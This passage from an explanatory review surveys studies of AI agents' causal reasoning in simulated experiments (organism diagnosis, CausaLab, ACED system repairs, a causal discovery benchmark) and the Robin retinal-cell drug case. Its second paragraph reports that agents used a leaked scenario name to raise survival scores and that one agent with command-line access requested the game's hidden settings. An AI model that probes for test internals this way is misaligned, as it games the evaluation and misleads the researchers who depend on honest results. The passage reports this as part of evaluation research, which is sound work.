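The marks for causal reasoning are uncertain too, because the language models that assigned them agreed only moderately on these criteria. But the agents' choices support the conclusion that few of them understood the mechanism. In about 10% of sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a design with a stronger one. Understanding the mechanism also seems to have helped. Among sessions with survival rates of 75% to 85% in the trials, those whose reports identified the mechanism did 3 points better in the final test than in the trials, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

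Some agents learned the mechanism another way. An early version of the game revealed the scenario's name, which could be as informative as "deployment zone trap". Agents from 13 models repeated the name in their reports in 20% to 62% of trials, and having it raised survival in those trials by 18.5 points on average. One agent with command-line access also requested the game's hidden settings. Chen and colleagues blocked access to both the name and the settings before collecting their main results.

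In all three studies, success at the task was weak evidence of causal understanding, but the agents failed in different ways. GPT-5.2 left out parts of the graph that it did not need. The agents in the simulated-organism study often named the wrong gene, and most of the agents designing drones did not identify a mechanism at all. Only naming the wrong gene is clearly a false causal conclusion drawn from an experiment.

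### Working out what each hypothesis predicts

To find out why agents misdiagnosed the organisms, Gogleva and colleagues took the records of 43 investigations, nearly all by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut each off just before the diagnosis. They then asked seven models about these records, with varying amounts of help, and about isolated results.

| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
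|---|---|
| One decisive result, two candidate faults, and the result each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| A full record, two candidate faults, and every result each fault predicts | 88–100% |
| A full record and two candidate faults | 51–74% |
| A full record only | 37–77% |
| Nothing (the model's own investigations of the same organisms) | 9–58% |

The models could interpret a decisive result and find a decisive experiment among about 22. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to work out for themselves what result each fault would produce, which is a basic requirement for an agent that experiments. In terms of the two-gene example, they could use the completed table of outcomes but had trouble filling it in.

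Guessing between two candidates would be right about half the time, so some models did no better than chance on the third task. But the drop may be partly due to the test's design. Each model had only 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, for its reasoning and answer, which is very little for tracing two faults through an unknown network of 20 genes. Qwen 3.5 also did better at naming the fault without help (77%) than at choosing between two (53%), which would be strange if deriving predictions were the only difficulty.

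When two faults predicted nearly the same outcome, the models correctly called the result uninformative in only 30% to 53% of cases. In the other cases, they usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the result, even though the difference was smaller than the noise.

Some failures in CausaLab look similar. GPT-5-mini left about half of its interventions unused in both successful and failed runs, so stopping early cannot be the whole explanation. But failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent had already collected. When Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against those data, its accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48% to 60%, or six more systems out of 50. Yu and colleagues' system for tracking hypotheses includes a similar check. Before accepting an answer, the system shows the agent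 all its hypotheses and evidence and lets it run further experiments. The whole system improved accuracy on a chemistry benchmark by up to 21% relative to the best alternative, though the check was only one of several changes.

Instead of reasoning in words, an agent could derive predictions by writing each hypothesis as a small program and running it. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent similarly uses ordinary numerical routines to compute predictions. This would help the agent work out what a hypothesis predicts, but it would still have to come up with a definite hypothesis about the network.

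### Newer models on a repair task

In October 2026, a different group, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, published results for newer models in *ACED*. Their main test gives an agent 15 experiments to find out why a simulated greenhouse, bioreactor or other production system is doing badly. The system has about 25 controls, some of which relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The agent's repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair found by searching the hidden model. The agent must also explain the fault by naming the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each relevant control works.

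OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired 53% of the systems, and repaired and correctly explained 43%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 44% and 32%, and for Claude Opus 5.5 they were about 37% and 17%. These figures are on a different scale from those for older models in the other studies, so they do not measure progress since then. Newer models still sometimes repair systems without correctly explaining them, although GPT-6 Astra correctly explained most of its repairs.

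ACED also records how far each investigation got. In more than 90% of systems, the two GPT-6 models' first runs tested a control that acts on the true cause on its own, but they ran a working repair in half or fewer. They most often lacked the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 failed at the beginning more often, testing such a control on its own in only 59% of systems. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. By contrast, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on simpler questions that specified which effect to estimate. Current agents seem to find it harder to decide what to test and how to combine the results than to estimate a specified effect.

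A simple program came close to the best agent, repairing 51% of the systems. It ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, then intervenes on the top ones to find out which work, so it uses correlations only to choose what to test. It had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, while the agents saw only the latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to look at earlier data. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the full history, the share of systems it both repaired and explained rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

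### Whether more experiments help

Gogleva and colleagues found that models that ran more experiments diagnosed more faults, but the same model did no better in sessions where it ran more. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the other sessions. They conclude that too little experimenting does not explain the failures.

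That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because nobody set the number of experiments. An agent may run more of them when an organism is difficult:

number of experiments ← difficulty → diagnosis

If so, extra experiments could help and still appear useless. Comparing results under different experiment budgets avoids this problem. In ACED, the share of systems that Claude Opus 5.5 repaired and explained rose by 13 percentage points when its budget doubled from 15 experiments to 30. In CausaLab, the first five interventions raised GPT-5.2's score for the graph from 0.47 to 0.79, but 15 more added only 0.01. Five interventions are enough to shift each of the five properties once, so the later ones may have provided little new information.

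An agent can also use interventions badly. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) gave agents small samples from linear systems of four to seven variables, let them make a few hard interventions, and scored the resulting arrows with the same F₁ measure.

| Method | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm, with a simple rule for choosing interventions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
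| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A graph drawn at random scored 0.24. The PC algorithm scored badly without interventions, mainly because it left most links undirected. Interventions let it add arrows, but the language models gained nothing from their own interventions. Statistical tools did not help the models either. With them, the models spent more steps on tests, intervened less and drew fewer arrows.

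An agent's choice of tests also matters. Agents experimenting on the simulated organisms diagnosed the fault correctly 71% of the time when they both raised and lowered the faulty component's activity, compared with 4% when they did only one. This makes sense because a gene stuck at high activity should respond to blocking but hardly at all to a further increase. However, an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly, so the comparison does not show how much the second test helps. Overall, the agents were not good at choosing informative experiments. About 24% of the experiments they chose could distinguish the true fault from a rival, compared with 19% of those chosen at random. Like the people who prefer to see their own hypothesis confirmed, the agents made little effort to find tests that would give different results under rival hypotheses.

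### Limits of the artificial systems

The hidden models in all these tests are small, and their designers know every variable in them. An agent never has to invent a concept like "repressor", or decide whether an instrument measures what it should. The designers also try to stop agents from relying on memory. Gogleva and colleagues use invented gene names, while ACED uses realistic names but randomizes each control's causal role. This is a good way to test reasoning from new evidence, but it removes the background knowledge that helps real scientists choose what to test. In a separate test, Gogleva's group found that using real human gene names made no difference, but the networks were still artificial, so knowledge of the real genes would not have helped.

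CausaLab's instructions may also have held the agents back. They required the agents to work out the frequency equation by causal reasoning and not by fitting curves to the data, although fitting a line is a good way to estimate a linear equation. The three main studies compare agents with programs and with each other, not with people, so it is hard to say whether a biologist would diagnose more than 55% of the organisms.

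Another weakness is that some models were run only once. In three runs of ACED on the same systems, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired and explained 43%, 22% and 31% of them. A 10-point difference between models that ran once is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The gap between repair and diagnosis is better supported, because it appeared in all seven models tested on the simulated organisms.

### A drug tested on retinal cells

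Real laboratories add difficulties that simulations leave out. One of the better-documented laboratory cases is Robin, a system that Ali Ghareeb and colleagues at FutureHouse, a non-profit, described in 2025. They asked it to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's language-model agents searched the literature and proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris. They also suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs. Human scientists ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and suggested what to do next.

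In the first round, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK made cultured retinal cells take up more material. Robin then suggested testing ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Human scientists carried out the intervention, adding the drug to some cells and not to others, and found that it also increased uptake. This comparison is good evidence that the drug affects uptake in these cells, but not that it would help patients.

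The evidence about the mechanism is weaker. Robin proposed measuring gene activity in treated and untreated cells, which showed that treatment raised the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. ABCA1 might explain the drug's effect, or the drug might affect the two separately:

- drug → ABCA1 → uptake
- ABCA1 ← drug → uptake

Both graphs predict that treated cells will have more ABCA1 activity and more uptake, so the measurement cannot distinguish them. An experiment that disables ABCA1 and then adds the drug could. If the first graph is right, the drug should no longer increase uptake.
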